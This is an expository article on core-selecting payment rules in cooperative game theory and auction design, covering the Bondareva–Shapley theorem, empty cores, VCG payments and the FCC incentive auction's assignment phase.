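# Core-selecting payment rules and what to do when the core is empty

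## Cooperative games, the core and payment rules

Cooperative game theory studies what groups can gain by acting together and how they might divide the gain. A division is in the core when no group of participants could do better by breaking away. Auction designers apply this idea through core-selecting payment rules, which set what each participant in an auction or exchange pays so that, judging by the bids, no group has a reason to leave and trade privately. According to *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025), the governments of Australia, Canada, Mexico, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and several other countries have used core-selecting auctions to sell wireless spectrum licences for many billions of dollars.

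These rules have two problems. Participants can often gain by misstating what things are worth to them, and the core of some games is empty.

### Games, blocking and the core

A cooperative game has a set N of players. Any group of them is a coalition, and the grand coalition contains everybody. Each coalition S has a value v(S), the total that S can secure alone, with v = 0 for the empty group. The members of S can split v(S) however they like, because money passes between them one for one (transferable utility). The model leaves out who speaks first, who makes offers and who can refuse them. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, sees this as a merit, since the predictions of models that specify every move can be highly sensitive to such details. Serrano also notes that the model assumes the players outside S cannot stop S from obtaining v(S).

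A payoff vector x lists what each player receives. Write x(S) for the total that goes to the members of S. Coalition S blocks x if x(S) < v(S), because its members could then leave, produce v(S) and share it so that every one of them is strictly better off. The core consists of the payoff vectors that distribute exactly what the grand coalition produces and that no coalition blocks:

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

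A single player counts as a coalition, so a core division gives each player at least what that player could get alone. This requirement is called individual rationality. *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) describes the core as the result of extending individual rationality from single players to coalitions.

The economist Francis Edgeworth described the idea of the core in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He called it a "final settlement", meaning a contract that the traders in a market cannot change by making new contracts among themselves. Donald Gillies introduced the core into game theory in his 1953 Princeton thesis, and Lloyd Shapley established it as a solution in its own right in 1955. Zhao (2018) argues in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley* that Shapley, not Gillies, was the first to define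 it.

An example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012) shows how to find a core. Mary, a senior partner, and two juniors, Peter and Paul, together earn 135. Mary could earn 50 alone and each junior 10. Mary and one junior could earn 90, and the two juniors without Mary 25. The juniors must therefore receive at least 25 between them, which limits Mary to 110. Mary must receive at least 50. If she receives exactly that, the juniors have 85 to share, enough to give each the 40 he needs to have no reason to leave with her. Mary can therefore receive anything from 50 to 110 in a stable division, and the core leaves the exact division to bargaining.

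Now take three players in identical positions. Each is worth 0 alone, any pair is worth 90, and all three together are worth 120:

v({1}) = v({2}) = v({3}) = 0
v({1,2}) = v({1,3}) = v({2,3}) = 90
v({1,2,3}) = 120

We will call this the 90/120 game. Full cooperation is worthwhile because all three players together produce 30 more than a pair can. An equal split of 120 gives each player 40, but any two players would then have 80 between them and could get 90 by leaving, so every pair blocks the equal split. The core might still contain an unequal split. The balancedness condition, which Bondareva (1963) and Shapley (1967) found independently, is a general test for whether the core is empty.

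### Games that share a cost

Often the players have a bill to divide. Let c(S) be the cost of serving coalition S separately and y(S) the total that its members pay. Paying less is now better, so the inequalities turn round. A coalition blocks when y(S) > c(S), that is, when its members pay more than it would cost them to go it alone, and the core becomes

y(N) = c(N), and y(S) ≤ c(S) for every coalition S.

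A game about sharing costs can be restated as a game about dividing savings. Suppose three towns need a water supply. Each town would spend 100 building alone, any two would spend 110 building together, and all three would spend 180 together. Cooperation therefore saves a pair 200 − 110 = 90 and all three towns 300 − 180 = 120, which gives the 90/120 game. If the three towns split the cost equally, each pays 60 and saves 40. Any two of them then pay a total of 120 for a supply they could build for 110, so they have the same objection to the equal split as in the savings game.

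### An auction as a cooperative game

An auction becomes a cooperative game when the seller is counted as a player. Maniyar (2026), in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, sets this out for auctions in which buyers bid on packages of items. A bid is a buyer's report of what each package is worth to that buyer, and it may be false. The auctioneer looks for the efficient allocation, the assignment of items that maximizes total value, but can only calculate it from the bids. Each buyer then pays the seller. A buyer's payoff is the value of the items received minus the payment. The seller's payoff is the sum of the payments, assuming the seller has no use for the goods. Payments move money from one player to another, so the payoffs always add up to the total value of the allocation, and the payment rule only determines how that value is divided.

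If a coalition S includes the seller, v(S) is the largest total value that the buyers in S could get from the items. Otherwise v(S) = 0, because the seller owns everything at the start and buyers on their own have nothing to trade. So as long as no buyer is losing money, the only coalitions that can block consist of the seller and some of the buyers. In practice, blocking means that some group of bidders has offered more in total than the winners are paying and the auctioneer has turned the offer down (Day and Milgrom, 2007, *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*), which a public agency would have trouble defending.

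Bichler and Waldherr (2022), in *Core Pricing in Combinatorial Exchanges with Financially Constrained Buyers*, give a minimal example. A seller has one item and no reserve price. Buyer 1 values the item at 5 and buyer 2 values it at 3. The coalition of the seller and buyer 1 is worth 5, that of the seller and buyer 2 is worth 3, that of all three is worth 5, and every other coalition is worth 0. Buyer 1 should get the item at some price p, which leaves the seller with p, buyer 1 with 5 − p and buyer 2 with nothing.

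If p were below 3, the seller and buyer 2 could agree on a price between p and 3, and both would gain. If p were above 5, buyer 1 would rather not buy. At any price from 3 to 5, no coalition can improve on the outcome, so these are the core prices.

### The VCG rule and truthful bidding

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, picks one payment for each buyer by asking what that buyer's presence costs the others:

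payment of buyer i = (highest total value the other buyers could reach if i were absent) − (total value the other buyers receive in the chosen allocation).

Each buyer i's payoff is the value of what i wins minus this, which equals v(N) − v(N without i), the amount by which i raises total value. In the one-item example, buyer 2 would have received the item, worth 3 to that buyer, if buyer 1 had stayed away, but instead receives nothing. Buyer 1 therefore pays 3 − 0 = 3 and has a payoff of 2. Buyer 2 pays 5 − 5 = 0. With a single item, VCG is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Its price of 3 is the lowest in the core range.

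A rule is truthful if reporting one's true values is best whatever the others report; the technical name is dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, prove that VCG has this property, and the proof is short. Under VCG a buyer's payoff has three parts:

- the buyer's true value for the items won,
- plus the value the other buyers report for what they receive,
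- minus a number that depends only on the other buyers' reports.

The buyer cannot influence the number subtracted at the end. If the buyer reports its true values, the auctioneer maximises the remaining sum. A false report may lead the auctioneer to maximise a different sum, so it cannot make the buyer better off.

In this example, neither buyer gains by bidding something other than their true value. If buyer 1 bids 4 instead of 5, the price is still 3. If buyer 1 bids 2, the item goes to buyer 2, and buyer 1 forgoes a gain of 2. Buyer 2 could win only by bidding above 5, and would then pay 5 for something worth 3 to them.

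A rule that charges the midpoint of the core range is core-selecting, but it rewards a false bid. With truthful bids, the price is 4. Buyer 1 can bid 3.20 instead, still win, and lower the price to 3.10.

Both can be true under Day and Milgrom's definition of "core-selecting", which requires the outcome to lie in the core of the game computed from the reports, whatever those reports are. The true values may define a different game. Suppose buyer 2 reports a value of 1 instead of the true value of 3. A price of 1 is then in the core of the reported game, although the seller and buyer 2 would both prefer to trade at 2. A core-selecting rule therefore guarantees stability only with respect to the reported values.

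### Participation and the budget

Individual rationality also applies to payment rules, where it requires that no participant end up worse off than by staying out. A buyer in an auction must therefore get a payoff of at least 0. VCG meets this requirement for buyers because adding a buyer can never lower the best total value.

Budget balance means that the payments sum to zero or, where the participants share a cost, that they cover it exactly, so that the organiser neither puts money in nor keeps any. It matters less when there is one seller, who keeps whatever the buyers pay, than in an exchange, where many participants may buy or sell and an operator collects from some and pays others. Some authors use a weaker definition. *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (2018) calls an exchange budget-balanced if the operator takes in enough to cover its payments, and reserves "strongly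 budget-balanced" for the exact version.

VCG can fail on either reading. Suppose one person owns an item and values it at 3, and a single buyer values it at 5. Trade creates a gain of 2, and neither can create any of it alone, so each one's contribution is the whole 2 and VCG awards 2 to each. The buyer pays 3, the owner receives 5, and the operator has to cover the missing 2. In the 1961 article that introduced the rule, William Vickrey wrote that the scheme's "basic drawback" was that the agency running the market would pay suppliers more than it received from purchasers (quoted in Ausubel and Milgrom). Changing the formula does not remove the difficulty, because by the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem no exchange can always be efficient, truthful, individually rational and budget-balanced at once.

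### Missing the core and having none

Stability can fail in two quite different ways, and discussions of payment rules often confuse them.

Truthful payments can fall outside the core even when the core is nonempty. Maniyar shows that an auction with one seller always has a nonempty core, because it contains the division that gives the seller all of v(N) and every buyer 0. Any coalition that includes the seller then has at least as much as it could produce by leaving, and a coalition of buyers alone produces nothing. But in an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, the winners of two spectrum licences pay nothing under the truthful VCG rule, while a losing bidder is offering $2 billion for the pair. A designer willing to give up truthfulness can instead select one of that auction's stable outcomes.

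In other games the core is empty. In Serrano's example, three people vote on how to divide 1, and any two of them form a winning majority. Every proposal gives at least one person something, which leaves the other two with less than 1 between them, so they can outvote it and take the whole amount. Even an organiser who knew everyone's true values could not choose payments that prevent this. The remaining options are to accept a weaker kind of stability, bring in money from outside, or justify ignoring some of the coalitions.

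An exchange with package bids can have an empty core, a result that *Competitive Equilibria in Combinatorial Exchanges with Financially Constrained Buyers* (2018) cites from Bikhchandani and Ostroy (2002). The paper adds that limits on buyers' budgets can also make the core empty when it otherwise would not be. *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* describes the core of an exchange with package bids as "in general empty" when the operator must end up with exactly nothing.

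Rostek and Yoder (2025), in *Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection*, study auctions of perfectly divisible goods in which bidders may sell as well as buy. In their model, the core can be non-empty whether or not bidders regard the goods as substitutes. VCG payments can still fall outside the core, even with a single good, because the bidders differ too much. This happens when most of the gains come from trades the bidders could already have made with each other before the auctioneer added any supply.

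## When a core exists and when it is empty

In the core, every coalition must receive at least what it could make alone, which sets a minimum on the total payout. The grand coalition has only v(N) to distribute, so a core exists exactly when the smallest total payout that satisfies every coalition is at most v(N). Finding that payout is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. A standard theorem about linear programs then gives a test for this condition.

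### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

The program is:

minimise x(N), subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

One of the constraints is x(N) ≥ v(N), so the minimum of x(N) is at least v(N). If the minimum equals v(N), any payoff vector that attains it is in the core. If the minimum is greater than v(N), the core is empty.

Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the dual gives each coalition S a weight λ(S) of zero or more:

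maximise the sum of λ(S)·v(S) over all coalitions S,
subject to: for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1.

*Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (2015) explains the weights in terms of time. Each player has one unit of time to divide among coalitions. Coalition S works together for a fraction λ(S) of the time and earns that fraction of v(S). The dual maximum is the most the players could earn from any timetable, including those in which a player works in several overlapping coalitions.

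No timetable can earn more than a payout that satisfies every coalition. To see this, take such a payout x, multiply each constraint x(S) ≥ v(S) by the weight λ(S), and add up the results:

sum of λ(S)·v(S) ≤ sum of λ(S)·x(S) = x(N).

The equality holds because each player's payoff appears once for every coalition the player belongs to, and the weights on those coalitions add up to 1. If x is in the core, x(N) equals v(N), so no timetable earns more than v(N) in a game with a nonempty core.

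The converse needs the strong duality theorem: if a linear program has an optimal solution, so does its dual, and the two optimal values are equal. The payout program has one, since large enough payments satisfy every coalition and the total cannot fall below v(N). So the cheapest satisfactory payout costs exactly what the best timetable earns. If no timetable earns more than v(N), that payout costs v(N) and lies in the core. This proves the Bondareva–Shapley theorem:

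The core is non-empty if and only if the sum of λ(S)·v(S) over all coalitions S is at most v(N) for every set of non-negative weights λ(S) in which the weights of the coalitions containing any given player add up to 1. Here v(S) is the total value coalition S can achieve on its own, and N is the set of all players.

A game that meets the condition is called balanced. According to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025), Olga Bondareva derived the theorem from duality in 1963, and Shapley gave a short proof using convex cones in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967). Both proofs rest on the same separating hyperplane theorem (*The κ-core and the κ-balancedness of TU games* (2022)).

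### Why the 90/120 game has no core

Suppose each pair in the 90/120 game works together half the time. Each player belongs to two pairs, so each player's time adds up to 1. The three pairs earn 45 each, or 135 in total. All three players together earn only 120, so the core is empty.

Adding up the pairs' demands gives the same answer. A stable division needs x₁ + x₂ ≥ 90, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 90 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 90. Adding these inequalities shows that twice the total payout must be at least 270, so the total must be at least 135. Among the three towns that share a water supply, no pair will pay more than 110. Adding the three limits and halving the sum shows that the towns will pay at most 165 in total, which is less than the bill of 180.

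Wolansky (2015), in *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games*, uses this game, scaled down so that a pair is worth 3/4 and all three players 1, to show that gains from merging do not guarantee a core. The game is superadditive: two separate groups never lose by joining forces. Superadditivity rules out one kind of objection, that the players would earn more by splitting into separate teams, because a split into teams is a timetable in which every weight is 0 or 1. It does not rule out timetables with overlapping teams. For a superadditive game with three players, Wolansky reduces the whole test to one inequality:

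v({1,2}) + v({1,3}) + v({2,3}) ≤ 2·v({1,2,3}).

In the 90/120 game the left side is 270 and the right side 240.

*On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (Cornet and Pintér, 2026) derives the theorem from the finance principle that a market without arbitrage has a consistent set of valuations. An empty core corresponds to an arbitrage. For example, a dealer who could buy all three players' time for 120 and resell it as three half-time pairs at 45 each, half the full-time rate of 90, would make a riskless profit of 15.

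Their paper also shows that the theorem can fail when there are infinitely many players. In one of its games, any k players are worth k, any group that leaves out exactly k players is worth −k, and the whole set is worth 0. The game is balanced, but its core is empty. Each player would have to receive at least 1, so the payoffs of larger and larger groups would grow without limit, which the definition of a division does not allow. With infinitely many players, the theorem needs an extra condition, such as a lower limit on what coalitions are worth. Auctions and exchanges have finitely many participants, so the simple version is enough for them.

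### Games that always have a core

For some families of games there is no need to run the test, because the structure of the game supplies a core division.

Every convex game has a nonempty core. In a convex game, a player adds at least as much to a large group as to any smaller group within it. If the players join one at a time, in any order, and each is paid what they add to those already there, the payments total v(N) and form a core division. To see why, consider any coalition S. Each member of S joined a group that included all the earlier members of S, and so received at least what they would have added to those earlier members alone. Those additions sum to v(S), so the members of S together receive at least v(S) and cannot gain by leaving.

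The 90/120 game is not convex, because the second player to arrive adds 90 and the third adds only 30. If each player is paid what they add, the payments are 0, 90 and 30. The first and third players then get 30 between them, but they could leave and get 90 together. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing gains that averages these payments over all orders of arrival. Shapley (1965) showed in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that the Shapley value of a convex game lies at the centre of gravity of the core's extreme points.

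**Assignment games.** Here each seller owns one item, such as a house, and each buyer wants at most one. If seller i will accept no less than sᵢ and buyer j would pay up to tᵢⱼ, a sale between them creates a gain aᵢⱼ = tᵢⱼ − sᵢ, or 0 if that is negative. A coalition is worth the total gain from its best matching of sellers to buyers. Solymosi (2023), in *Sensitivity of fair prices in assignment markets*, points out that only pairs and single players matter for the core, since the value of any larger coalition is the sum of the values of the pairs and singles it splits into. So a payoff uᵢ for each seller and vⱼ for each buyer, none of them negative, is stable if

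uᵢ + vⱼ ≥ aᵢⱼ for every seller i and buyer j,

and the total equals the value of the best matching.

By duality, the smallest total payoff that satisfies every pair equals the total earnings of the best timetable, in which people may divide their time among several partners. The core is non-empty if no such timetable earns more than the best full-time matching. Suppose a timetable contains a closed loop of part-time partnerships. Sellers and buyers alternate around the loop, so it has an even number of partnerships, and time can move from every second partnership to the ones in between, or the reverse. At least one of these directions does not reduce earnings, and time can keep moving that way until a partnership disappears. Open chains can be simplified in a similar way, until only full-time partnerships remain.

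Jenő Egerváry proved the underlying equality in 1931. Four decades later, Shapley and Martin Shubik used linear programming to show that the core is exactly the set of optimal dual solutions. Vazirani (2023) proves in *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* that only players who are matched in every best matching can receive a positive core payoff.

The guarantee depends on the market having two sides. Vazirani illustrates this with a tennis club that enters teams in a doubles tournament. In mixed doubles, each team pairs a woman with a man, and there is always a core division of the club's earnings. If any two members can form a team, the core can be empty. Suppose the club has three members and any two would earn 90. It can enter only one team, so it earns 90, but a timetable in which each pair plays half the time would earn 135. The argument about alternating links fails here because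 the three partnerships form a loop with an odd number of links.

**Linear production games.** Each player owns some resources, and a coalition pools its members' resources to make the most profitable mix of products. The coalition's value is the optimum of a linear program, and the dual of that program gives a price for each resource. Guillermo Owen showed in 1975 that paying each player the value of their resources at these prices gives a division in the core.

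At the dual prices for the grand coalition, everybody's resources together are worth exactly v(N), by strong duality. The only restriction on the prices is that the resources used in each product must be worth at least what the product sells for. This restriction is the same for every coalition, so the same prices are allowed in the dual of any coalition S. At these prices, S's resources are worth at least the minimum of that dual, which equals v(S). So if each player is paid the value of their resources, every coalition receives at least what it could make alone.

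For example, suppose a chair sells for 10 and takes one plank and one hour of work. Player 1 owns three planks, and players 2 and 3 have two hours each. Together they make three chairs, earn 30 and have an hour left over. Another hour would add no revenue, so the price of an hour is 0, the price of a plank is 10, and player 1 receives all 30. These are the only optimal dual prices, but the core also contains other divisions, such as 10 for each player. Dual prices therefore give a core point but not necessarily every one.

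*From Individual to Shared Ownership* (2026) applies Owen's method to investors who share capacity. Each investor's resource is their demand in each period, and their share is the sum over all periods of that demand times the period's dual price. The method depends on linearity. In nonlinear problems, even a whole-number solution to the relaxed problem does not guarantee that a core exists (*Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* (2026)).

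**Games with a veto player.** In a simple game, every coalition either wins and is worth 1 or loses and is worth 0, and adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. A veto player is one who belongs to every winning coalition. If the grand coalition wins, the core is non-empty exactly when there is a veto player, and it then consists of the divisions that give everything to the veto players (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009, *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*).

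In any core allocation, a player without a veto receives nothing, because some coalition wins without them and must receive the whole 1. If nobody has a veto, everyone would have to receive nothing even though there is 1 to distribute, so the core is empty. This happens when three people divide a sum by majority vote. If one of them also had a veto, there would be a core, and that person would receive the whole sum.

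The seller in an auction is indispensable in the same way, so giving the seller all the value is always a core division, however complicated the package bids are.

### An exchange with no core

Once several people own the goods, nobody need be indispensable. Suppose three traders hold one good each:

- Trader 1 owns a and values a and b together at 90.
- Trader 2 owns b and values b and c together at 90.
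- Trader 3 owns c and values c and a together at 90.

Each trader values only the pair they want, and a third good adds nothing to its value. A trader alone can make 0. Any two traders hold a pair that one of them wants, so they can make 90. All three together can also make only 90, because any two of the wanted pairs share a good, so only one trader can get the pair they want.

If each pair of traders operated half the time, the three pairs would earn 135 in total, more than the three traders can earn together, so the core is empty. Whatever the terms of a deal, two of the traders can always do better by leaving out the third. Suppose trader 1 buys b from trader 2 for 45. Trader 3 gains nothing from this deal, and can offer c to trader 2 for 20. Trader 2 would then keep b and have the pair b and c, worth 90, which leaves 70 after paying trader 3, instead of 45. Trader 1 would now gain nothing,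 and can offer a to trader 3 for 45. Trader 3 would then keep c and have the pair a and c, for a gain of 45 instead of 20.

This instability depends on who owns the goods. If a single seller owned a, b and c and the three traders were only buyers, the total gain would still be 90. The two losing buyers would each pay up to 90, so the winner would have to pay 90 and the outcome would be stable.

The core's emptiness also depends on the goods being indivisible. Suppose that half of each good in a wanted pair is worth 45. All three traders can then have half of what they want at once, for a total of 135, and a payoff of 45 each is in the core. In effect, the grand coalition carries out the half-time timetable itself. The same reasoning applies whenever traders exchange divisible goods and have concave valuations, meaning that the average of two bundles is never worth less than the average of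 their values. The grand coalition can run each smaller coalition's plan at a reduced scale, so it makes at least as much as any timetable and the game is balanced. Package bids on indivisible goods are not concave.

### Shared decisions on a network

The core can be empty even when no one trades goods. In *A market-based approach for enabling inter-area reserve exchange*, Karaca, Delikaraoglou and Kamgarpour (2021) study electricity areas, such as countries, linked by transmission lines. The two areas at the ends of each line must agree how much of its capacity to withdraw from the day-ahead energy market and set aside for exchanging reserves, the backup generation that covers imbalances. The decision changes both areas' costs. A coalition can change the arrangement only on lines between its own members, so an area on its own is worth 0.

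Karaca and colleagues report that the core is usually empty in their problem. In their example, three areas are joined in a triangle, and each area gains from using either of its lines but loses if it uses both heavily. From their figures, the three pairs can gain 0.996, 0.822 and 0.758 euros on their own, and all three areas together can gain 1.101 euros. The pairs' values total 2.576, more than twice 1.101, so the game fails the three-player test. As in the three-trader exchange, each pair has a good plan, but the plans conflict.

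A star-shaped network, in which every line runs to one central area, always has a core. A coalition without the centre has no lines to adjust and is worth nothing, so the centre is as indispensable as the seller in an auction. Giving the centre the whole gain is therefore stable, though the areas at the edge may well object to it.

### A linear program that detects an empty core

*Core and pricing equilibria in combinatorial exchanges* (Bichler and Waldherr, 2017) gives a linear program whose dual shows whether the core of a general package exchange is empty. The full program is in *Competitive Equilibria in Combinatorial Exchanges with Financially Constrained Buyers*. It has a variable for every complete allocation, meaning every way of deciding who supplies and who receives each package. The variables must add up to 1, and the program always has an optimal solution that selects a single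 allocation, so its optimal value is the true v(N), achieved without splitting packages.

The variables of the dual are a payoff for each participant, a price for each package and participant, and a number π that belongs to the constraint of selecting one allocation. The dual is:

minimise (the sum of all participants' payoffs) + π, subject to
- each buyer's payoff ≥ the value of any package to that buyer − its price to that buyer,
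- each seller's payoff ≥ the price of any package to that seller − the seller's own value for it,
- π ≥ what buyers pay − what sellers receive, for every possible allocation.

So π is the largest margin an operator could make at these prices by choosing an allocation. By strong duality, the minimum equals v(N). If an optimal solution has π = 0, the operator keeps nothing and the participants share all of v(N).

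An optimal solution with π = 0 is also stable. For any coalition and the best trades it could make internally, adding up the members' payoff constraints shows that their payoffs total at least the gains from those trades, minus the difference between what the buyers pay and what the sellers receive. That difference is at most π, which is 0, so the coalition already has at least what it could make by leaving. Bichler and Waldherr also prove the converse, that a non-empty core coincides with the optimal solutions in which π = 0. The core is therefore empty exactly when no such solution exists. An earlier program by Sushil Bikhchandani and Joseph Ostroy (2002) also produced equilibrium prices, but in an exchange these did not always account for the whole core.

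To apply the test to the three-trader example, we split each trader into a seller who owns the good and a buyer who wants the pair, because the program treats buyers and sellers as separate people. This gives six participants and three possible deals, each between one buyer and two sellers, and v(N) is still 90. For each deal, the constraints require the payoffs of its three members plus π to be at least 90. But the payoffs of all six participants plus π total exactly 90, which leaves nothing for the three people outside the deal. Every participant is outside at least one deal, so every payoff must be 0, π must be 90, and the core is empty.

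### What makes checking hard

*Competitive Equilibria in Combinatorial Exchanges with Financially Constrained Buyers* concludes that checking whether the core is empty takes polynomial time, because linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. But that time is polynomial in the size of the linear program, which can be enormous. With ten items, ten buyers and one seller, each item can go to any buyer or stay unsold, which gives 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, allocations. Even finding the best allocation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Buyers' budget limits make the problem harder still.

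The original payout program is difficult for a different reason. It has one constraint for every coalition. Thirty participants can form more than a billion coalitions, and in a package exchange, finding the value of each is itself an NP-hard problem. Vazirani remarks that for this reason the Bondareva–Shapley theorem had no useful consequences for algorithms, whereas the assignment game has a small linear program with a structure that algorithms can exploit. Vazirani also cites proofs that even checking whether a single proposed division is in the core is co-NP-hard for some matching games and for network flow games, so there is probably no quick general method.

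To apply the theorem, we need to check only the minimal balanced collections, not every possible timetable. These are sets of coalitions that can fill every player's time exactly, but could not if any coalition were removed. *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025) shows that each contains at most n coalitions, where n is the number of players, and has only one possible set of weights. With three players there are six such collections. Five are the ways to split the players into separate teams, and the sixth consists of all three pairs, each working half the time.

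But the number of collections grows very quickly. Bludov and Zuev prove that it approaches 2^(n² − n + 1)/n! as the number of players n grows, a formula that gives about 7 × 10²⁰ for ten players. Researchers have listed all the collections only for games with up to seven players. *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013) concludes that the balancedness condition "cannot reasonably be used" to test a given game.

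Showing that a core is empty is often easier than showing that it is not. A proof of emptiness needs at most n coalitions, with their values and weights. In the 90/120 game, the three pairs are enough. Confirming that a division is in the core requires ruling out every coalition that might block it.

In practice, designers avoid listing all the coalitions. Karaca and colleagues describe constraint generation, which starts with a few coalitions and finds a provisional division that satisfies them. A second optimisation finds the coalition with the strongest objection to that division. The designer adds that coalition's constraint and solves the program again, repeating these steps until no objections remain or the constraints cannot all be satisfied. Karaca and colleagues say this usually takes only a few rounds, although each round involves solving another allocation problem.

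## Keeping truthful bidding and giving up the core

The core of an auction with a single seller is never empty, so a designer can always choose an outcome in it. Designers who give up the core usually do so to keep bidding truthful, and VCG is the rule that does this.

### The case for VCG

A government selling licences usually wants them to go to the firms that can do the most with them, but only the firms know what the licences are worth. Because VCG is truthful, a firm gains nothing by guessing what rivals will bid. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* points out that this puts all bidders on an equal footing. VCG also picks the allocation with the highest total value, never leaves a buyer worse off for taking part, and never pays buyers to participate.

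Maniyar notes that VCG is the only rule with all four properties if the set of possible valuations is "regular". This means that each buyer's valuation can vary independently of the others', that any mixture of two possible valuations is also possible, and that a buyer might value everything at zero. The argument starts from a theorem that Bengt Holmström proved in 1979. On a regular domain, every efficient and truthful rule charges

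payment of buyer i = hᵢ − (total value the other buyers receive),

where hᵢ depends only on the other buyers' reports. To find hᵢ, suppose buyer i values everything at zero. Any positive payment would make buyer i worse off for taking part, and the rule allows no negative ones, so the payment is 0. This means that hᵢ is the total value the others receive when i adds nothing, which is also the highest total they could reach if i were absent. Since hᵢ does not depend on i's report, it stays the same when i's values are positive, and the payment is the VCG payment.

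Anyone who objects to a VCG outcome therefore has to give up one of the four properties. Core outcomes are always efficient, never leave a buyer worse off and never involve negative payments, so a designer who insists on the core has to give up truthfulness.

### Two winners who pay nothing

The standard example against VCG is Ausubel and Milgrom's two-licence example, with values in billions of dollars. There are two items, a and b, and three buyers who each value what they want at 2. Buyer 1 wants only the pair, buyer 2 wants a, and buyer 3 wants b. The efficient allocation gives a to buyer 2 and b to buyer 3, for a total value of 4. Without buyer 2, the other buyers could get a total value of at most 2, and they already get 2 in the efficient allocation. So buyer 2 pays 2 − 2 = 0, and by the same calculation buyer 3 also pays 0.

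The seller and buyer 1 both end up with nothing, although they could trade the pair for 1 and each gain 1. For the outcome to be in the core, the two winners would have to pay at least 2 in total. VCG charges them less because it calculates each winner's payment by removing only that winner. Removing either one makes the remaining buyers no better off, so each pays nothing. Removing both would let buyer 1 have the pair, but VCG charges nobody for this joint effect.

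Revenue can also fall when another buyer joins the auction. With only buyers 1 and 2, the winner would pay 2. Adding buyer 3 reduces revenue to 0, so the seller would do better to exclude buyer 3.

The same weakness lets a bidder profit from false names. Suppose buyer 1's only rival is a firm that values the pair at 1. The firm loses if it bids honestly, but it could register two companies, have one bid 2 for a and the other 2 for b, and win both items for nothing. VCG makes truthful bidding best only for a bidder who bids under a single name. Rostek and Yoder list both points among the practical reasons for wanting core outcomes, which in a one-sided auction make false-name bidding unprofitable and ensure that extra bidders never reduce revenue.

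### VCG in the FCC's incentive auction

In 2016–17 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held an auction to move spectrum from television broadcasters to mobile carriers. The main phase determined how many frequency blocks each carrier won in each area. An assignment phase, which used VCG payments, then determined which specific blocks each carrier received.

One assignment covered the areas around De Kalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin, which had seven blocks, A to G. T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular had won three blocks each and Dish Network one. T-Mobile bid $3.5 million for BCD and U.S. Cellular bid $8.7 million for EFG. Both got those blocks and paid nothing. Dish had bid about $237,000 for block G but received A.

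Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov (2017), in *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction*, explain how this happened. The rules guaranteed each carrier adjacent blocks, so Dish could win G only if the other two carriers took ABC and DEF, for which they had bid much less. Either carrier's large bid was enough to prevent this, so Dish would have missed G even if the other had bid nothing. VCG therefore charged neither of them for Dish's loss. If neither had bid, Dish would have won G, so core payments would have totalled at least $237,000.

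All three authors worked on the auction, and they checked each of its 228 assignments, treating the bids as true values. In 38 of them, or one in six, the payments were too low to be in the core. In three, bidders paid nothing despite competing bids, which as far as the authors know had never happened in a real auction. With the same bids, core payments would have raised the assignment phase's revenue from about $135.9 million to $140.3 million, or 3.25%. The authors put little weight on this comparison because bidders would probably have bid differently under another rule. The stakes were also small, with the assignment phase bringing in only about 0.7% of what the carriers paid, because they regarded the blocks as nearly equivalent. The problem therefore does occur in practice, but these figures are a poor guide to its size in an auction where packages matter more.

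The FCC may have had a good reason to choose VCG here. Only revenue from the main phase counted towards the target that the auction had to reach to close, and a carrier that expected to pay little in the assignment phase could afford to bid more in the main one. But under VCG, bidders can sometimes damage a rival at little or no cost to themselves. To make this harder, the FCC hid which assignments were feasible by offering bidders some options that could not win. Ausubel and colleagues conclude that a core-selecting rule is probably better whenever the regulator does not mind which phase the money comes from.

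### When VCG payments are in the core

The VCG outcome is sometimes in the core, and an exact condition determines when. Buyer i's marginal contribution is mᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i). VCG gives each buyer i a payoff of mᵢ and leaves the seller with the rest, v(N) minus the sum of the mᵢ.

Take any coalition that includes the seller, and let T be the set of buyers it leaves out. Its members receive v(N) minus the marginal contributions of the buyers in T. On their own they could make v(N without T). So they have no reason to leave if

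v(N) − v(N without T) ≥ the sum of mᵢ over all buyers i in T.

A coalition without the seller is worth 0 and cannot block, because no mᵢ is negative. VCG payoffs are therefore in the core exactly when the inequality holds for every set T of buyers. Sushil Bikhchandani and Joseph Ostroy proved this in 2002. Economists then call the buyers substitutes, meaning that removing a group of them reduces total value by at least the sum of the reductions from removing each member alone. Buyers 2 and 3 in the two-item example are not substitutes. Removing either one reduces total value by 2, but removing both also reduces it by only 2, because buyer 1 then takes the pair.

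A related condition applies to goods rather than buyers. Goods are gross substitutes for a buyer if raising the prices of some never reduces the buyer's demand for the others. If this holds for every buyer, the buyers are substitutes and the VCG outcome is in the core. Ausubel and Milgrom proved a partial converse in 2002. If the goods are not substitutes for even one buyer, one can always add three buyers who value each package at the sum of its parts, with values that put the VCG outcome outside the core. So a designer who cannot rule out complementary goods, such as licences for neighbouring regions that are worth more together, cannot count on the VCG outcome being in the core.

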